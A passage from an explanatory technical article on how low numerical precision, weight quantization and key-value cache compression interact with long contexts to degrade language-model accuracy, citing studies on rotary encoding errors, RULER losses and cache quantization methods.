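The numbers in that phrase are token numbers, which work like entry numbers in a list, although the phrase sounds like it describes a rounding error. Neighboring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so being slightly off is enough to produce nonsense. A rounding error in a logit would normally have led the model to pick another plausible word.

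OpenAI reported that inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations. It did not explain why. Low precision could have contributed, but so could many other programming errors. OpenAI rolled out a fix, and the service was back to normal by the next morning.

Answers can also get worse when the model and its arithmetic are working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about Claude in spring 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The software that runs the model was unaffected.

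## Do long contexts and low precision make each other worse?

Rounding changes an answer only when the top two tokens have close scores, and a long context can bring those scores closer by drawing attention away from the right evidence. Long contexts and low precision could therefore do more harm together than testing each separately would suggest.

### How rounding can erase a token

A model cannot tell some inputs apart if they are long enough and its numerical precision is low enough. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved this for two inputs that are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more. As the inputs grow, the final hidden vectors from which the model predicts the next token get closer together. In exact arithmetic they could always differ slightly, but beyond some length a computer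 rounds them to the same vector. The model then has to treat both inputs alike, so if it is asked how many tokens each contains, at least one answer will be wrong.

Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse. Besides the repeated last token, their proof assumes that information about a token's position fades with distance.

A toy case shows how length and precision combine. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to $n$ tokens. All but one have the value 1, and the last has the value 0. The head returns the average,

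$$\frac{(n-1)\cdot 1+0}{n}=1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Just below 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart. Once $n$ passes 512, the average is closer to 1 than to the next number down, so it rounds to exactly 1 and the zero no longer affects the result. This happens above 4,096 tokens in fp16 and above about 34 million in fp32. Each bit removed from the fraction halves the length the head can handle.

Barbero and colleagues looked for such failures in Gemini 1.5. They gave it a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. In the smaller model Gemma 7B, they compared the final vectors for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one. By about 50 digits, the difference was already close to the limit of the number format. Putting a comma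 after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

The Gemini test is weaker evidence than the Gemma measurement. The string ended in a new digit, which the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers also did not vary the precision, so diluted attention alone could have caused the errors. Gemini did much better with a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. A hint can't restore a digit that rounding has removed from every vector, so information about the zero must have survived somewhere in the model.

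Real models have protections that the toy case lacks. Each token's vector passes directly to the next layer, with the output of attention added to it. The vector at the zero therefore still represents a zero, and a later head can attend to it. The proof needs a repeated last token because this direct path would otherwise preserve the difference between the last two tokens. A model also has many heads, and one may focus sharply on the unusual token.

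The way the model represents the digits also matters, because floating-point numbers are much denser near zero. If the common token had the value 0 and the rare one the value 1, the average would be $1/n$, which bf16 can store easily even for a million tokens.

### Positions that depend on where you start counting

The theorem also assumes that positional signals fade with distance, which may not hold in most current models. These models use rotary position encoding, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that its signals do not always fade.

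Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, using a different speed for each pair. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score is

$$(R_iq)\cdot(R_jk)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k).$$

Only the distance between the two tokens matters, just as turning a whole clock does not change the angle between its hands. Adding 1,000 to every position should therefore leave the scores unchanged.

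Rounding can make the attention score between two tokens depend on their absolute positions, not just the distance between them. Take $q=k=(1,0)$ and a rotation of one radian per position. The exact score for any two neighboring tokens is $\cos 1\approx 0.5403$. If the software rounds the rotated coordinates to bf16 before multiplying them, the score is 0.5391 for positions 0 and 1 but 0.5401 for positions 1 and 2.

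Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, measured the effect in Llama 2 7B by shifting all the positions in 50 texts of 4,096 tokens by up to 2,000 places. The shift changed the attention weights in bf16 but not in fp32. The change was also small in a bf16 model with random weights, so training must amplify it. Most of the change was in the attention from other tokens to the first token. The error in the first token's scores also grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

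To test whether this affects accuracy, they trained the model for contexts of 128,000 tokens. Each training window contained several documents, and no document could attend to another. In exact arithmetic, restarting the position numbers at each document should give the same results as continuing them from one document to the next, but restarting them gave consistently better results on the RULER benchmark.

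Wang and colleagues hypothesize that in bf16 the model partly relies on absolute positions, so it performs worse when documents start at many different positions. Training both versions in fp32 would test this, because the advantage should disappear if the hypothesis is right.

### Quantized weights at 128,000 tokens

The findings above concern ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Quantization rounds much more coarsely, and most tests of it use short prompts. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested it on long contexts with 9,700 examples. They used two models from the Llama 3.1 family and three from Qwen2.5, with 7 to 72 billion weights, and quantized each with five methods, two with 8 bits and three with 4. Every run used greedy decoding.

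Averaged over all tasks, the 8-bit methods lost less than 1 percentage point compared with bf16, while the three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The largest loss came from BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit option in widely used software.

The averages hide the effect of length. On RULER, where the model has to find values hidden in a long text, every method performed about as well as bf16 at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the worst 4-bit method lost 23 points on average, while the 8-bit methods stayed within 5 points of bf16. One would expect this pattern if length and rounding made each other worse.

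The losses, however, varied widely between models and tests. On a multilingual version of the test, BNB-nf4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B's by 0.6. It was also the best method for the small Llama on that test, yet the same model lost 30.7 points with it on the English version. Someone who tried only one model on one benchmark could have concluded that 4-bit storage was harmless, or that it was ruinous. Losses also tended to be larger in other languages than in English.

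The retrieval scores don't show whether the extra errors are mix-ups, because returning a value from the wrong place lowers the score as much as replying that nothing was there.

The study's biography test gives clearer evidence about facts stored in the weights. Models wrote short biographies of 100 people, and software checked the claims against search results. The 4-bit methods lowered the score by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, and most of that drop came from answers with no checkable claims. Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers for 29% of the people in bf16 and 52% with BNB-nf4. The main change at lower precision was that models declined to answer more often, whereas the lossy-database picture predicts more blended facts.

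### Why would length make rounding worse?

Mekala and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, suggest that the long-context losses are "possibly" due to rounding errors in the rotary encoding. Their own setup gives a reason to doubt this conjecture. The 4-bit methods rounded only the weights and left the rest of the calculation in 16 bits. The bf16 models used for comparison had the same kind of position errors, so these errors alone can't explain the difference between the 4-bit and bf16 models.

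Rounded weights may also interact with positions when a model's context is extended. Developers often extend it by stretching the model's rotary encoding, so that 32,000 tokens span roughly the angles the model learned for 4,000. *Q-ROAR* (2025) tested quantized versions of Llama 2 7B with this kind of stretching. They stayed close to the fp16 model at the original 4,096 tokens, but their accuracy fell clearly after stretching to 32,000 or 64,000. A related analysis, *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025), attributes the problem partly to stretched positions amplifying unusually large values. Rescaling some weights reduced perplexity on long texts by 14 to 21%.

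That mechanism is more direct, but it doesn't fit all of Mekala and colleagues' results. They stretched the positions of the Qwen models beyond 32,000 tokens, and the largest one still did no worse on the multilingual test.

A simpler explanation needs no special role for positions. Suppose rounding adds a random error to every attention score, with a standard deviation of 1. Because the softmax uses exponentials, errors upward add more than errors downward take away. On average, the irrelevant tokens together gain a factor of $e^{1/2}\approx 1.65$, as if there were 65% more of them. In the earlier example of dilution, where the right token scores 10 above the rest, its share of the attention would change like this if its own score stayed exact:

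| Other tokens | Share without errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| 100,000 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

The same rounding is nearly harmless in the short context but reduces the right token's share of attention by about a third in the long one. It is unclear whether this accounts for the measured losses. Mekala and colleagues found that the easiest retrieval task was not always the least affected, so a shrinking lead is unlikely to be the full explanation.

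### Rounding the context itself

Companies also quantize the key-value cache, which takes up the most memory when prompts are long.

*Kitty* (2025) reports almost no loss for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B when their caches are stored in 4 bits with KIVI, a widely used method for rounding caches. At 2 bits, the same method lowered their average scores by about 15 and 10 points, respectively.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D-Quant*, measured how such losses change with length. They compared KIVI with their own method, each using slightly more than 2 bits per number, on RULER. The table gives the 16-bit scores in percent and the losses in points:

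| Context, in tokens | Qwen3 8B, 16 bits | Loss with KIVI | Loss with D-Quant | Llama 3.1 8B, 16 bits | Loss with KIVI | Loss with D-Quant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.7 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 95.7 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| 16,000 | 93.3 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 94.7 | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 | 72.1 | 38.3 | 1.2 | 76.4 | 24.6 | 1.8 |

The damage from rounding grows steadily with context length in KIVI but hardly grows at all in D-Quant, even though both methods use the same amount of memory. Longer contexts can therefore make the damage from low precision worse, but how much worse depends on the method.

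D-Quant does better because it uses its bits more efficiently. The few very large entries in each key make the rounding of the rest less accurate, just as one large weight does in its group. D-Quant first rotates the vectors to spread the large entries out, then subtracts the average key. In Qwen3 8B, with eight possible values per number, these steps cut the squared rounding error in the keys from 181% of the signal to 0.5%. D-Quant also gives common values shorter codes than rare ones, which makes room for eight possible values per key entry instead of the four in an ordinary 2-bit format.

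Su and colleagues use more bits for keys than for values. An error in a key changes an attention score, and the softmax can magnify that change. Raising a score by 0.7 is enough to double the token's weight relative to the others. An error in a value only enters the weighted average taken after the softmax.

The measured loss in accuracy depends on the test as well as the method. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) reports that five models with 2-bit caches found a single hidden fact every time in contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. KIVI also scored 100% on this test, but lost 8 to 15 points at similar lengths in Su and colleagues' harder tests.

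### Answers that drift from their sources

*Faithfulness Is Not Free* (Asad, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing for mix-ups. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B a question and retrieved documents, then stored the documents' cache in 16, 8 or 4 bits and changed nothing else. They used 300 questions from each of two sets, with one, three or five passages per question.

The 8-bit cache was nearly as good as the original, but rounding to 4 bits removed information the model needed. On the first set, the 4-bit cache turned 133 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10. On the second set, it turned 117 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 24. When Dutta and colleagues quantized weights, the gains and losses were much closer to balancing out.

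Even when an answer's correctness stayed the same, the documents often supported it less well. On the first set, a Claude model judged that 231 such answers had become less faithful to the documents and 24 more faithful. The damage was greater when more of the passages were irrelevant. It also seemed to grow with the number of passages, but only three passage counts were compared, so the trend could be due to chance.

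With one passage from the second set, the 4-bit cache also reduced refusals from 51.3% to 31.7%. Llama refused more often when asked for biographies, so lower precision does not reliably push refusals in either direction.

These results come from one fairly small model and a simple rounding method that puts 64 entries of a token's key on a shared scale. KIVI instead gives each entry position its own scale across tokens, which isolates the unusually large entries. This may be why *Kitty* found so little damage at 4 bits. The 59-point loss from Mekala and colleagues came from 4-bit weights, although Asad and colleagues cite it as a result for storage below 4 bits.

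Some systems save memory by deleting tokens from the cache instead of rounding their stored values. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer in the text was Mike Medavoy, but the compression method had deleted the few tokens that spelled his name. The remaining text still seemed on topic, and the model answered "Kevin Smith".

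In 366 test cases where the evidence had been lost, the unmodified model gave a confident wrong answer 232 times. After a little training on such examples, it did so 7 times. The training taught the model to recognize that the names were missing, though it could not restore them.

Deletion can also be uneven. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that common compression methods delete far more of some instructions than of others, so the model follows one and neglects another. In both cases, the output looks confused because the model is working from an incomplete prompt.

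### Long answers may matter more than long prompts

A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens, which also go into the cache. *WUSH-KV* (2026) tested three methods of storing the cache in 2 bits on Qwen3 models. On programming problems, Qwen3 32B scored 61.9% with a 16-bit cache, 43.1% with the best 2-bit method and 1.0% with the worst. In many of the failures, the model did not finish its answer. With one 2-bit method, Qwen3 8B reached its limit of 92,160 tokens without a valid answer on 71% of the problems, compared with 11% with a 16-bit cache.

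According to *KVarN* (2026), errors build up during long answers because the stored vectors of a few tokens have the wrong scale. With the scale corrected, a model using a cache of 2.3 bits per number was nearly as accurate as the original on mathematics and programming tests.

Results on newer designs also suggest that the harm from low precision depends on the answer's length. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 combine attention with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. *ReplaySSM* (2026) reports that with this summary in a 4-bit format, accuracy held up on prompts of about 130,000 tokens with answers of at most 81 tokens, but fell on short prompts with long answers. Where it fell, the gap to fp32 widened as the answers got longer.

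### Do the losses persist in newer models?

The finding that 4-bit weights hurt long-context retrieval has some independent support. *CAGE* (2025) reports an average RULER score of 88.3 for Llama 3.1 8B at full precision and 65.1 after 4-bit rounding with GPTQ. This 23-point loss is close to the 21 points that Mekala and colleagues measured for the same model and method. The score was 41.5 with plain rounding and 73.2 when the model was trained with rounded weights.

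*QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) argues that rounding a finished model is riskier with newer models, because reasoning and agent tasks involve long contexts in which errors can accumulate. Some developers now prepare for this during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a million-token context that was trained with 4-bit expert weights. It also used 4-bit numbers in the component that selects which parts of the context to attend to.

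Published scores often don't cover long contexts and low precision together. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, says that 4-bit precision lowers scores by 0.6 points for its model with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points for its model with 32 billion. It adds that these benchmarks use short contexts and do not establish how accurate the models are at their full context length.
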